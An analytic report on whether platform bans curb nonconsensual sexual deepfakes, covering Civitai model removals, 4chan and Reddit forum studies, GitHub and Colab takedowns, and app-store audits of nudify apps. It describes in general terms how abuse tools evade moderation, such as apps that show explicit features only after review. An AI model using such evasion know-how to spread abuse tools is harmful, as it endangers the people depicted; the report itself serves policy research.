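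Suppose downloads of the banned models fall from 100,000 a week to 30,000 across all hosts, while downloads in the comparison group rise from 200,000 to 220,000. Relative to the comparison group, downloads of the banned models have fallen by 73% (0.30 ÷ 1.10 − 1). Without the comparison group, the fall would appear to be 70%. A comparison would also help account for other changes at Civitai, such as the loss of card payments and the 2025 restriction on access from the UK that Wagner and Cetinic mention.

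The period before the ban should end by 23 April. After that date Civitai had made the models harder to find, which would reduce downloads, while people who feared a ban were saving copies, which would increase them. A volunteer who downloads 5,000 models in a week adds 5,000 downloads but is only one user. The period after the ban should last at least a year, because the first few months might only show how long people take to learn about the copies.

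Following a fixed list of files would still miss replacements. Hawkins and colleagues found tutorials that promised a new LoRA in as little as 15 minutes on a computer with a powerful graphics card. If a model of an actress disappears and someone makes a new one, her likeness is available again, but the new file has a different hash. So researchers should also count downloads by the person depicted. Wagner and Cetinic took a first step when they grouped models of the same person and identified 8,243 individuals, though their method worked only for people with a public record.

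Existing download figures are not good enough to show whether the archive is now the main source. *Monet* reports an average of 23,023 downloads per entry on the archive and 1,549 on Civitai, but the archive lists models from other sites, so its figures may include downloads that took place on those sites, possibly years earlier. Averages are also sensitive to a few very popular models. The most popular one had 19 million downloads, and if it is among the archive's entries, it alone adds about 2,300 to the average.

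Download counts miss people who use models without downloading them. Two companies that run image models for customers offered 3,930 of the models in *Monet*, including 151 of real people. Neither company publishes how often people use each model. Civitai and Hugging Face have the most useful download records, but nobody has yet published a comparison of those records for the same models before and after the ban.

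## Forum records: what users did when a tool was removed

Download records don't show what people do when they can't find a model they looked for. Some of them ask for help in public, so forum posts are partial evidence of what they do next. To compare 4chan and Reddit, Medeiros and colleagues collected 282,154 comments from one long-running 4chan discussion and 78,308 posts and comments from six Reddit forums about sexual AI content, all written between 9 June and 21 November 2025. They read only the text and did not open any images.

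### How the researchers labelled the posts

Two researchers labelled 400 of the 4chan comments by hand, recording each commenter's role and actions, such as asking for an image, sharing a file or teaching someone. They then trained a program to label the remaining comments in the same way, and used keywords to find mentions of tools.

Medeiros and colleagues tested the program's labels on another 200 comments using the F1 score, which equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the program's labels that are correct and *R* is the share of the correct labels that it finds. The score was 0.92 for tools, 0.85 for roles and 0.68 for actions. A program would also score 0.68 if 90% of its labels were correct but it found only 55% of the correct labels. Medeiros and colleagues say that most errors were missed labels, so their counts are probably too low. The test also provides little evidence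 about rare labels, because if the 200 comments were typical, only about a dozen asked for an image and two or three came from a teacher.

Reddit posts were too varied for this program, so the researchers searched them for the names of 54 commercial nudify apps and found 3,683 posts and comments that mentioned one. They checked 400 of these matches by hand, and 399 were correct.

### The rise in July and August

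Mentions of tools on 4chan rose briefly in July and August 2025, after Civitai's May ban on models of real people. One user wrote in July that members had been making new LoRAs privately since the ban, but that models of two celebrities were still impossible to find. This is one comment, but it describes both effects people expect from a ban, with some users replacing the models they had lost and others going without.

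Medeiros and colleagues suggest that the rise may reflect displacement from Civitai to 4chan. Their data cannot establish this, because the archive they used begins more than two weeks after the ban. We therefore can't use it to check whether users mentioned tools more often in July than in April. The busiest period may even have come before the first recorded comment, since 404 Media reported that volunteers had begun organising in May to save the models.

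Part of the rise could be because the June data cover only 22 days. At a constant daily rate, July's total would be 41% higher than June's. That would not explain why mentions fell again after August. Other events could also have prompted discussion, such as a rival model-sharing site's new restrictions on celebrity models, which 404 Media reported that July. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found extra posts on another 4chan board but did not count mentions of tools.

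The count of mentions also combines users who offer a LoRA with users who cannot find one. More mentions could mean that files were circulating more freely, or that more people were searching for them without success. Over the whole period, 4,975 comments asked for a tool or for information about one, and 1,241 shared one.

Some users had alternatives that the Civitai ban did not affect. Users mentioned Grok, xAI's chatbot, 1,295 times, about 13% of all mentions of models. Paid nudify apps seem to have been a less attractive substitute for this group. About 30% of reactions to links to these apps were negative, whereas about 90% of reactions to shared LoRAs were positive.

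People who target someone they know may not need a LoRA. Cui and colleagues found that almost three-quarters of requests on 4chan's Adult Requests board concerned people who were not celebrities, and that current tools can make a fake from a single photo. The LoRAs that users shared there overwhelmingly depicted celebrities, so removing them may protect celebrities more than classmates or colleagues.

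### Most requests for images went unanswered

People who cannot use a tool can ask someone else to make an image for them. Medeiros and colleagues found that this rarely worked. Of 17,702 requests for images, 62 (0.4%) received a reply that contained an image or a tool. For requests of all kinds, including those for files and advice, the figure was 3.7%.

The 0.4% answer rate is probably much too low, because a request counts as unanswered if the program fails to recognise a reply as an answer. Other users responded to 7,365 of the requests, and fewer than one in a hundred of these counted as answered, even though 42% of all comments in the discussion contained an image or video. The paper also describes most months as having about three answers to 100–200 requests, which doesn't fit a total of 17,702 requests, or more than 3,000 a month.

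Cui and colleagues provide a useful check because they used face recognition to identify which requests were answered. They counted a request as answered if a sexual fake anywhere in the thread showed the same person as the photo in the request. For requests without a photo, they matched names.

| | Medeiros and colleagues | Cui and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where on 4chan | One recurring discussion on a general board | Adult Requests board |
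| Period | June to November 2025 | January to March 2026 |
| Requests for images | 17,702 | 16,876 |
| What counts as an answer | A reply that the program labels as sharing an image or tool | A fake of the same person in the same thread |
| Requests answered | 62 (0.4%) | 3,814 (22.6%) |

The 22.6% could be too low, because face recognition misses unclear faces. It could also be too high, because someone may have posted a fake of the same celebrity without seeing the request. Part of the gap between the studies may be real, since the Adult Requests board exists for such requests. But even there, more than three-quarters of requests seem to have gone unanswered.

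Most people who ask other users for a free image do not get one. This makes it more likely that removing a tool has some effect, because people who lose access to it cannot rely on others for free images. They can still pay, however, and Cui and colleagues found makers who used free images to advertise private commissions.

Supply also depends on a fairly small number of people. Cui and colleagues identified 61 named users who each posted at least five fakes. Together they posted 21% of the fakes in the data, and one posted 780. Requests peaked when that person opened new threads, so losing a prolific maker might reduce requests as well as images. But about 91% of posts on the board were anonymous, so we don't know how concentrated the supply really is.

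### Teachers and new creators

Users who cannot get an image from someone else may learn to make their own. Comments by users who taught others made up only 1.3% of the 4chan discussion that Medeiros and colleagues studied. These users shared guides, recommended files and helped fix problems.

Users also replaced material that had disappeared. In October 2025, one user asked how to label pictures for training a LoRA and whether anyone had a copy of a guide to preparing them. A teacher who had saved the guide reposted it, and the user later shared their first AI-generated image. Many of the guides that Medeiros and colleagues examined had gone offline before they submitted their paper, but a guide is easy to repost if one reader has saved it.

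The researchers followed the 391 users who posted under a name to see how people became creators. Of these users, 172 shared generated images at some point, and 71 of those had first appeared in another role, usually chatting. Forty of the 71 (56.3%) had been in contact with a teacher before becoming creators.

This result is suggestive, but it comes from only 71 people. Even if they were a random sample of new creators, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 45% to 67%. They are not a random sample, because more than 95% of comments were anonymous and people who choose a name may be unusually committed. Ten named users wrote 7,929 of the 12,069 named comments, which leaves about 11 comments each for the rest. A newly named user might be an experienced creator who used to post anonymously.

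The bigger problem is the lack of a comparison with the 219 named users who never shared an image. If 123 of them (56%) had also been in contact with a teacher, the rate would be the same in both groups, and contact would not predict who became a creator. If only 44 (20%) had, teaching would look much more important. Even then, the most eager users might both ask more questions and be more likely to succeed without help.

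Medeiros and colleagues say 56.3% may be an underestimate, because some users had already become creators before the data began. Including those users would increase the number of new creators but could move the percentage in either direction. The figure is more likely to be an underestimate if some of the 71 had met a teacher before 9 June, because the data would miss that contact.

Interviews support the idea that beginners depend on help. For *Unlimited Realm of Exploration and Experimentation*, Mink, Qin and Redmiles (2026) interviewed 28 people who make sexual content with AI. One moderator of a large community said that some members arrive knowing "absolutely nothing" and come to learn. Only three of the 28 had formal education in AI, although 11 had coding experience. One interviewee, who had joined many online groups to learn how to train a model, found the most talented people in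 the groups devoted to sexual content.

These interviews also show why the teaching would be hard to cut off. Mink and colleagues recruited from communities that forbid nonconsensual sexual images of real people, yet three interviewees said they had made such images. The skills are the same whether the subject is invented or real, so someone can learn them in a community that follows the rules. On 4chan, about 90% of teachers' comments were anonymous, which makes the teachers difficult to ban. But 17 of the 61 prolific makers whom Cui and colleagues identified also gave technical advice, so removing prolific makers would reduce both the supply of images and the help available.

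### An app changes its reward terms

Medeiros and colleagues' Reddit analysis covered only posts and comments that mentioned paid apps, which need customers rather than skilled users. Many of these apps give users free credits when someone buys credits through their personal link. Of the 1,543 Reddit users who mentioned a nudify app, 1,021 shared at least one such link.

On average, promoters shared links in only 2.4 posts or comments each, often under someone else's popular post. One post from July 2025 attracted 380 further replies with links, which were still arriving when the data ended in November. Most promoters were not dedicated advertisers, so banning a few busy accounts would do little to stop the promotion, but changing the rewards affects every promoter at once.

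In October 2025, the company whose app had been the most frequently mentioned until then added a clause to its terms that allowed it to end its reward schemes and remove credits from users' accounts. Mentions of the app then fell sharply. Most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits, so promotion must have fallen even more than total mentions.

Medeiros and colleagues conclude that a provider can reduce the spread of its own tool. The timing and the complaints make this plausible, but it is a single case, and they did not test whether other apps saw a similar fall. They also had no figures for customers or images, and an app may keep its existing customers after those customers stop recruiting new ones. In the simple model of bans used earlier, losing promoters would mainly reduce *N*, the number of people who would get the tool without a ban, because fewer people would come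 across it.

Some users moved to competing apps. In another Reddit thread from October, people asked what had happened to an app that had stopped working. One hoped it would return, as a different app had after earlier takedowns, and another posted a link to an alternative. Switching was easy because many promoters already had links to several apps. Of the 1,543 users who mentioned an app, 419 had posted links to more than one, and some advertised as many as 11.

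### What existing rules do not reach

Technical safeguards tend to assume that a tool's developer wants to prevent abuse. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) examines what happens when the developer does not. It compares open face-swapping models and nearly 200 nudify programs with the safeguards in a 2024 report by the US standards agency NIST. The NIST report is non-binding guidance, but it summarizes well the methods that companies and governments were considering.

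Ding and Suresh identify three gaps. One is that many of the safeguards aim to make AI images recognisable as fake, for example with labels or watermarks. This helps against political deception, but a sexual fake can hurt the person it depicts even if everyone knows it is fake. Some nudify tools already label their own images.

Other safeguards work better for images of children than for images of adults. Every child abuse image is illegal, and law enforcement agencies keep databases of known ones, so companies can search training data for them. Companies can't use a similar database to determine whether an adult consented, because consent is usually not visible in the picture.

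Filters on what users type can work on a company's image generator, which follows written instructions, but a nudify program may need only a photo. Its developer also has no reason to add a filter that would defeat the program's purpose. Ding and Suresh add that new tools quickly replace those that platforms take down, although they do not measure how quickly this happens or how many users switch to them.

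American law has a similar gap. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, a later paper co-written by Ding and Suresh, reviewed 63 state laws on sexual deepfakes and found that only five explicitly addressed the companies or developers behind the technology. Even those five differ, since Tennessee's law depends on what a tool was designed to do and Arkansas's on how people have used it. In May 2026, Minnesota passed a law against websites, apps and other services that let users nudify a picture, but the paper concludes that it does not cover the underlying models.

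In October 2025, a 4chan user asked whether the new federal law had led to any arrests over posts on the site, and another replied that it had not. Some experienced members said they shared their more extreme images in encrypted private groups because they believed the law did not apply there. Researchers cannot count what people share in such groups, so a fall in public posts could overstate the effect of a law or a ban.

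The public discussion also moved from its old board to Adult Requests on 21 November 2025. Medeiros and colleagues had to stop collecting data because the new board's archives prohibit automated copying.

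## Case histories of deepfake code removed from GitHub

Forum members can repost a LoRA or a guide in minutes, but a face-swapping program needs developers to fix its bugs and keep it working on new computers. Many developers do that work on GitHub, which acted against deepfake programs in 2019 and 2024. In 2022, Google restricted a computing service that users of these programs relied on.

### What happens when a code host disables a project

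Programmers usually work on a clone, a full copy of a repository and its earlier versions on their own machine. If GitHub disables the project, new visitors can't download it from that page, but existing clones still work, just as the Tornado Cash pools kept running after GitHub took down their code. Even people who lose access to a private repository keep their clones, according to GitHub's *What happens to forks when a repository is deleted or changes visibility*. Anyone with a clone can upload it to another host, or back to GitHub under a new name.

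If an owner deletes a public repository, its forks stay online and GitHub makes one of them the new parent, according to documentation that ChuckLu (2021) quotes in *What happens to the forks when deleting the original repository*. When GitHub removes a project, it can also disable the forks. But a clone that someone uploads as a new repository does not appear in the list of forks, so staff have to search for it or wait for a complaint.

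Bug reports are easier to lose than code because GitHub stores them separately, so a clone does not include them. When GitHub removes a project, its users lose the record of known problems and fixes unless someone saved it, and they stop getting updates from that address.

An owner can also archive a project, which makes it read-only. People sometimes describe an archived project as closed, although anyone can still download it.

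| Action | New downloads from that page | Existing forks | Updates and bug reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner deletes a public repository | Stop | Stay online | Stop |
| Owner archives it | Continue | Stay online | Stop |
| GitHub disables it | Stop | Stay online unless GitHub disables them too | Stop |
| GitHub puts it behind a login page | Continue for people with an account | Stay online | Continue |

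### DeepNude, June and July 2019

DeepNude was a $50 nudify program. Its makers withdrew it on 27 June 2019, after press coverage and about four days of heavy demand, according to Poynter (2019). The BBC's *App that can remove women's clothes from images shut down* reported that the makers promised refunds and asked owners not to share their copies. The Daily Dot quotes the makers' prediction that some copies would end up on the web anyway.

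The Register (2019) found that by 2 July, programmers had fixed bugs in the program and removed the marks that labelled its pictures as fake. One chat group with thousands of members offered a modified version. Within five days of the withdrawal, people could therefore get a more reliable program than the one the makers had sold.

Users also uploaded their own versions to GitHub. GitHub had disabled several of them by 9 July, the date Slashdot gives for Motherboard's report. The exact number is unclear because GitHub's statement refers to one project, while Motherboard describes multiple repositories. GitHub said it investigated complaints but did not look for such material itself. It had no specific rule on deepfake tools at the time, so it relied on its general rules, including a ban on sexually obscene content.

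The removal did not last even on GitHub. Alptraum (2019) reported in *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn't the Software* on 16 July that open-source copies had surfaced on GitHub in the preceding days. These could have been new uploads or copies that GitHub had missed.

The DeepNude case is almost useless for measuring how much a removal slows a program's spread. The program was on sale for only about four days, so there is no earlier trend to project forward. Many people must also have learned of it from the news stories that led to its withdrawal.

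### Google stops deepfake training on Colab

Training a deepfake model takes a powerful graphics card. Google's Colab service lets people run code on Google's machines through a web browser, and its basic version is free. Motherboard reported that one offshoot of DeepFaceLab, the popular face-swapping program, let people make deepfakes on Colab without buying a card, when cards were expensive and scarce.

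In May 2022, Google added "creating deepfakes" to the list of activities it does not allow on Colab. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the change followed regular reviews of abuse, according to Insider Apps. The Decoder's *Google bans deepfake training in Colab* reports that Matt Tora, who co-develops the deepfake program FaceSwap, thought Google mainly wanted to keep the machines free for AI researchers. The same list bars password cracking and cryptocurrency mining, so either explanation is plausible.

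Accounts differ on how completely Google's ban on deepfakes in Colab worked at first. The Decoder reported that DeepFaceLab users saw a warning that Google might restrict their access, while FaceSwap users saw none. Input's *Google quietly bans deepfakes on its Colab coding platform* reported that the DeepFaceLab version no longer worked for the public. It was also unclear whether the ban covered paying customers. By April 2024, Google's *Frequently Asked Questions* listed deepfakes as barred on all Google-managed Colab machines, free or paid. Users could still connect Colab to their own computers.

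Unlike the removal of a repository, this ban could affect people who already had the program, because they needed computing power every time they trained a model. It was probably hardest on beginners who had no suitable graphics card and did not want to pay. People willing to pay had other options. The Decoder pointed out that many cloud companies rented out graphics cards fairly cheaply.

Nobody has published figures for how many people trained deepfakes on Colab before or after the ban. MrDeepfakes was still busy in late 2023, so the ban did not end production. But a few hundred prolific members, who were the least likely to depend on a free service, made nearly all of the site's videos. The number of beginners could therefore have fallen a lot without much effect on the number of videos.

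### GitHub's 2024 rule and its critics

In April 2024, GitHub proposed a rule against projects that are "designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest in any way" the making of synthetic intimate imagery or disinformation. GitHub invited comments on *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* until 20 May, and the rule took effect afterward.

GitHub argues that removing dual-use code also hurts defenders, because security researchers study exploit code to learn how to detect attacks. It already allowed such code for research while banning projects that people were using in active attacks, and it wanted to treat deepfake code the same way. In GitHub's public discussion *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, staff explained that general-purpose image models such as Stable Diffusion could stay, and that they would judge a project partly by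 how its developers described its intended use. They promised only to make harmful tools much less available "to a mass audience", not to eliminate them.

Several developers objected that the rule was vague or would achieve little. One pointed out that people commonly make deepfakes with Stable Diffusion, which the rule doesn't cover. Another asked what would happen if a developer marketed a tool as something else. That loophole is a serious weakness, because a developer can rewrite a description in a minute. However, a nudify tool is harder for beginners to find if its developer can't advertise its purpose, as with the banned Civitai models that volunteers uploaded to Hugging Face under generic names.

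In a letter to GitHub, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2024), an American campaign group, blamed the company's "developer-first" moderation and weak enforcement for a 20% rise in "nudification" repositories between May 2023 and February 2024. NCOSE's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* adds that GitHub emphasises how removals harm developers but overlooks how much they help victims.

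The 20% figure predates the rule, so it provides a baseline but can't show whether the rule worked. It also gives an abandoned copy the same weight as a program with thousands of users. If GitHub removed one popular program and five people uploaded copies that hardly anyone found, the number of repositories would rise while the number of new users fell.

GitHub and NCOSE disagree less about programs whose only purpose is to undress people, since the rule bans those. The harder cases are programs that have lawful users but are also used to make sexual deepfakes.

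### Did GitHub remove DeepFaceLab?

DeepFaceLab was one of these harder cases. People had used it to make well-known videos such as the Tom Cruise deepfakes, but Motherboard reported that its GitHub page also directed users to MrDeepfakes for its main guide and training data.

During the 2024 discussion, DeepFaceLab's main developer wrote that GitHub was going to remove his repository in three days. A GitHub employee offered him more time and said the company hoped he would keep the project public "with a few modifications". The employee added that GitHub would now expect projects not to link to sites that promote and distribute synthetic intimate imagery. The developer later reported that GitHub's support staff had told him to remove his links to MrDeepfakes. He objected that the links led only to its forum, and he worried that GitHub would delete the project under a later policy anyway.

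In spring 2024, GitHub threatened to remove DeepFaceLab but was willing to keep the code if the links were removed. NCOSE's *VICTORY! Microsoft's GitHub Takes Concrete Steps to Combat Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, which appeared after a White House announcement that September, says that GitHub removed DeepFaceLab and several other repositories. NCOSE gives no date for the removal and no source for its claim that people used DeepFaceLab's code to make 95% of all deepfakes.

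The GitHub discussion is better evidence of what the company demanded, because both sides were writing at the time. But it ends before NCOSE's announcement, so it cannot rule out a later removal. Ecosyste.ms' *Topic* page on deepfakes, which ranks open-source projects by popularity, did not include DeepFaceLab in January 2026. GitHub may have removed the project, or it may have lacked the "deepfake" label. The same page marks the developer's sister program for live video as archived. If he archived DeepFaceLab too, its page would have looked closed while the code remained available, which could explain the conflicting accounts. GitHub's threat is well documented, but it is unclear whether the company carried it out.

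Removing the links may have mattered even if the code stayed. Timmerman and colleagues had traced a route from YouTube tutorials to MrDeepfakes that ran through DeepFaceLab's GitHub pages, so without the links, new users would have had to find the forum some other way. Nobody seems to have measured how many fewer people reached it.

### "This genie's out of the bottle"

Many developers think that removing deepfake code is pointless. For *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), Widder, Nafus and colleagues interviewed 11 people involved in an open-source deepfake project, which they do not name. They chose the project because its leaders publicly opposed sexual deepfakes made without consent. Its support channels had more than 500 users online at once.

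The interviewees said that refusing or removing code would change little, because everyone who had the program would still have it and several other programs did the same job. If the leaders added a filter against pornography, someone could publish a fork without it, and users might then move to a version whose community had no rules against abuse. One interviewee recalled that copies of a program used by music pirates spread widely after GitHub removed it.

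These beliefs come from 11 volunteers on one unusually principled project, and people who build a tool have an obvious reason to believe it would exist without them. Some also qualified the argument by accepting that stopping work would "delay" deepfake technology, which might be one aim of a ban. One thought technical restrictions would stop many people who wanted to make pornography, because such users "just want the end result" and only very good programmers could remove the restrictions.

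The argument is stronger for existing copies than for future versions. Suppose that each year new graphics cards and operating systems stop an unmaintained program from working on 30% of the computers that could still run it. After three years, it would work on about a third of the original computers (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). One capable volunteer could reverse this, so the effect of losing the maintainers depends on whether anyone replaces them.

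Volunteers may be hard to replace. A moderator told Widder and colleagues that giving up open-source status would "kill the project", partly because it would lose free help and ideas. In the GitHub discussion, one developer said that because of the new rule he would not publish a face-replacement method he had worked on for years and would offer it only to "VIP customers". If he meant it, the rule reduced the supply of open code before GitHub had removed anything of his. This would also keep the method from researchers who build deepfake detectors, which GitHub had said it wanted to avoid.

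Pressure from platforms had also changed the project that Widder and colleagues studied. Google had dropped it from search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page, and Discord had banned some of its members. In response, its leaders publicly condemned abusive uses and worked with GitHub to delete pornographic images from old bug reports. They also adopted a code of conduct, partly because GitHub required one before it would lift the login page. They refused to help anyone who asked about making pornography, and considered this refusal their best means of control.

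Despite this pressure, one leader ignored the pornographic use of the program that he sometimes saw in crash reports, because the reports helped him improve the software. The login page may have put off casual visitors, as Reddit's warning pages did, but the interviews cannot show how many.

### What stars and forks can reveal

GitHub users can star a project to bookmark it publicly. In January 2026, the most popular face-swapping project on the Ecosyste.ms page had 76,348 stars and 11,131 forks, and its developers had updated it within the previous few weeks. It needs only one picture of a face, whereas MrDeepfakes members had advised each other to collect thousands. The second most popular, DeepFaceLab's archived sister program, had 29,834 stars and 922 forks. A third project, still active, had 26,198 stars and 4,192 forks.

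These numbers support the interviewees' claim that other programs would come along, but not the fear that users would all follow a fork. The most popular face-swapping project that Ecosyste.ms labels as a fork had only 182 stars. Some successors may have started as copies without that label, but interest seems to have moved mainly to newer and easier programs. If so, a ban on an old program loses much of its value once a better one appears, even if nobody revives the old one.

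Star counts are a poor measure of misuse, however. Film-makers, streamers and researchers also star these projects, and a person who stars a project may never run it. Someone who wants to make a fake nude of a colleague may prefer not to star the software publicly, and can download public code without an account. Fork counts have similar problems, because many forks are routine.

The totals are also a poor measure of a ban's effect. Stars accumulate over years, and most people never remove them, so a project can lose nearly all its users while its count hardly changes. If GitHub disables a project with 30,000 stars and its users switch to a new copy, the copy starts from zero, and its low count would make the ban look far more effective than it was.

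## App-store audits: nudify apps on Apple's and Google's stores

Apple and Google have much more control over their app stores than GitHub has over copies of a program. They review apps before listing them, take a share of what users pay, and can see how many people install each app. But they don't publish those records, so outsiders have to search the stores for nudify apps to learn whether the companies enforce their bans. The Tech Transparency Project did this three times in 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) describes the project as a research arm of the nonprofit Campaign for Accountability.

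### How an audit works

Auditors search a store, test the apps they find, report the offending ones to the store's owner and count how many disappear. The first of the three audits, the Tech Transparency Project's *Nudify Apps Widely Available in Apple and Google App Stores*, appeared in January. The testers searched both stores for words such as "nudify" and "undress" and tried dozens of apps from the top results, plus dozens more from a list from the news channel CNBC.

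The testers used AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. They asked image and video generators to undress a clothed woman, and they used face-swapping apps to put her face on a nude body. They did not pay for any features, so when an app had no free ones, they relied on the templates it displayed. This method could miss an app that shows its worst features only to paying users.

The project also counted apps that went no further than putting a woman in a bikini or other minimal clothing. Some developers object. One chatbot company replied that swimwear is not sexual content, and a lawyer for a face-swapping app said that Google had investigated the app after the January report and found no violation. A fake bikini picture of a classmate can still humiliate her. This disagreement about what to ban accounts for part of the gap between the number of apps reported and the number removed.

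### What the companies removed

The January audit found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 on Apple's store. Since 38 were on both, there were 64 different apps. Apple told CNBC it had removed 28, while the project counted 27. Google removed 31. Each company removed a little over half of the apps found on its store.

| 2026 | How investigators found the apps | Apps found | Removed by Apple | Removed by Google |
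|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Store searches and a list from CNBC | 47 on Apple, 55 on Google | 27 or 28 | 31 |
| April | Top ten results for seven search terms | 18 on Apple, 20 on Google | 15 | 7 |
| July | San Francisco city attorney's investigation | 8 on Apple, 5 on Google | 3 | 5 |
| October | First 15 results for 14 search terms, using teenagers' accounts | 135 across both stores | 25 | 6 |
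| November | Analysis of a network's code and websites | More than 400 apps and web domains | 19 | No figure |

The April audit, the Tech Transparency Project's *Apple and Google Are Steering Users to Nudify Apps*, followed a more regular procedure. Testers with new accounts entered seven search terms in each store and tried the first ten results for each. The searches returned 46 different apps on Apple's store and 49 on Google's, and about 40% of them could undress a woman or show her in minimal clothing. Each store's 70 results included repeats, so nudify apps could have made up more or less than 40% of the results.

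The stores also directed users to the apps. Three of the seven Apple searches had an advert for a nudify app as the top result, and search terms that Apple suggested led to nine such apps. Google's suggestions led to two. 404 Media had already reported in 2024 that Google showed promoted results for similar searches. Adverts and suggestions can increase demand by reaching people who might not have found a tool on their own.

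Apple removed 15 apps after the April report. According to 9to5Mac's *New report claims App Store search suggestions and ads steered users*, Apple also gave the developers of six others 14 days to fix their apps and found no violation in another seven. That total of 28 exceeds the 18 in the project's main count, probably because the project also reported apps it found through Apple's suggestions. Google removed seven apps and said it was still investigating.

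In May, a coalition of 55 groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC (2026), asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google. San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, who had already sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, wrote to both companies in July. He demanded that they remove 13 apps, most of them marketed as face-swapping tools. He also wrote that California law prohibits supporting services that create deepfake pornography, and that both companies took a cut of the apps' sales, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple ordered to remove 8 AI nonconsensual undressing apps*.

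Google removed all five of the apps on its store. Apple removed three of the eight on its store, began closing the accounts of those apps' developers, and told four other developers to fix violations. Apple's statement, which appears in Engadget's *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*, does not account for the eighth app.

Google also said it had removed "hundreds" of apps with nudify features. It gave no dates, but the January and April audits together led to only 38 known removals from its store. Outside auditors probably miss most of Google's enforcement, so the removals in the table are a poor measure of how much enforcement either company does.

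### Test accounts for a 13-year-old

For the October audit, the Tech Transparency Project set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two on each store. One account in each pair had parental controls that limited him to apps rated suitable for his age. On Apple's store, the account without controls could get 61 nudify apps and the one with controls could get 24, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). On Google's store, the account without controls could get 47 and the one with controls could get 51.

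This is the closest any of the audits came to a controlled comparison. Apple's controls blocked the boy from about 60% of the apps, while Google's blocked none overall. Both stores base age ratings on developers' descriptions of their own apps, so a developer can get around the controls with a misleading description. But the comparison covers only which apps were available. The auditors approved the downloads themselves from a parent's account, and a real parent might have refused.

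In the October round, unlike the earlier ones, the removals came before the project asked Apple for comment. Apple had removed 25 of the apps and Google six by 28 September, and the project made that request on about 13 October. The removals were therefore probably not a response to the audit. They may have resulted from the companies' own checks, user complaints or pressure following the July letters.

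By October both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". The auditors still found plenty of apps by searching for more general terms. But a search block could work even if every app stays in the store, because someone who types "nudify" out of curiosity may give up when nothing appears. When Reddit hid two communities from its search results and put warnings in front of them, the number of new users fell by more than half. Neither Apple nor Google has published figures on what people did after a blocked search.

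### Comparing one audit with the next

The audits found 102 listings in January, 38 in April and 135 apps in October. These totals are not evidence of a trend, because the project sampled the stores differently each time and would have got different totals even if the stores had not changed. January's sample included CNBC's list, April's stopped at ten results per search, and October's used twice as many search terms and went down to the fifteenth result.

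Some apps stayed in the stores but changed. In the spring, the auditors retested three apps that had shown a woman topless or naked in January. All three now blocked those requests but still showed her in a bikini. A Polish developer also said in January that he had tightened his app's filters on the day he replied to the auditors. Counting removals misses these changes, which may protect people about as well as removal. But the retests used only a few requests, and different wording might have got around the new filters.

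Only a few of the apps in the April report seem to have been in the January one. The others could be replacements for apps that Apple and Google had removed, or older apps that the January searches missed. The reports rarely include the date an app first appeared in a store, so they provide little evidence for either explanation. If displacement were happening, new apps would appear soon after a removal and gain users as fast as the old ones lost them.

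### Apps that changed after review

On 16 October, three days after the Tech Transparency Project asked for comment, Apple announced stricter rules. The new rules explicitly forbid apps that generate intimate images of people without consent and require developers to prevent and remove such images. Apple also tightened its rule against hidden features because some developers add a nudify feature only after passing review, which Apple calls bait-and-switch.

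A few weeks later, WIRED described a network of more than 400 connected apps and web domains that did this. Many of the apps claimed to offer everyday services such as language lessons or fitness coaching. According to the excerpts Tsai quotes, the network had been publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a week. AppleInsider reported that Apple removed 19 of the apps.

The stores' reviews missed these apps before listing them because a server controlled by the developers determined, when someone installed an app, whether it showed the ordinary version or the explicit one. A reviewer who saw the ordinary version would have had no reason to reject the app.

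Apple gave a slightly different explanation in a statement quoted by Gangwar (2026), in *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store*. It said that the apps had complied with its rules when it reviewed them and that the developers later replaced the approved content with pornography. But Bouchaud, who analysed the code for the investigation, found that the server chose a version separately for each user. Apple could catch a change made for everyone by checking each app again a week later, but when versions vary by user, the second check might look as harmless as the first unless the reviewer could pass for an ordinary customer.

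The same problem affects audits. People who arrived through the network's explicit adverts on Meta's platforms seemed more likely to see the explicit version, so an auditor who found one of these apps through a store search could easily have judged it harmless. The Tech Transparency Project's counts are therefore probably too low for apps of this kind, although its broad definition raises them for others.

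Removing 19 apps probably did little to slow a network that could publish dozens in a week. Stopping the adverts might do more, because few people looking for a nudify app would install one listed as a language course unless an advert led them to it. HackForums' ban on booter adverts is an encouraging precedent, since attacks fell for 13 weeks even though every booter stayed online. No published figures show how many people installed the network's apps or how many of them came from adverts.

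Several accounts describe the size of the network imprecisely. Gangwar describes more than 400 apps and websites "on the Play Store and App Store", and *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* (Sherman, 2026) refers to a network of over 400 apps. WIRED's total includes web domains as well as apps, so dividing 19 by 400 does not give the share of apps that Apple removed.

Closing a developer's account could make it harder to replace a banned app than removing that app alone, since the developer loses every app on the account. It can also punish the wrong people. Tsai quotes Phillip Shoemaker, the former head of Apple's app review, on a photo-app developer who lost an account without learning which app or behaviour was at fault. Shoemaker says that a separate fraud team used to make these decisions, but that since mid-2026 the review staff have made some themselves with no apparent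 oversight. He adds that Apple's rules are deliberately vague because he wanted reviewers to be able to judge new kinds of apps. Stricter enforcement against nudify apps therefore carries a risk similar to the one GitHub worried about with dual-use code.

### What 5.5 billion downloads means

The most quoted figures from the audits are the apps' total downloads, from the analytics company AppMagic. The totals were 705 million in January, 483 million in April and 5.5 billion in October. Lifetime downloads of the same apps can't fall, so the drop between January and April must come from a different choice of apps. The October jump probably has the same cause, because that audit's more general search terms would have brought in popular photo and video editors.

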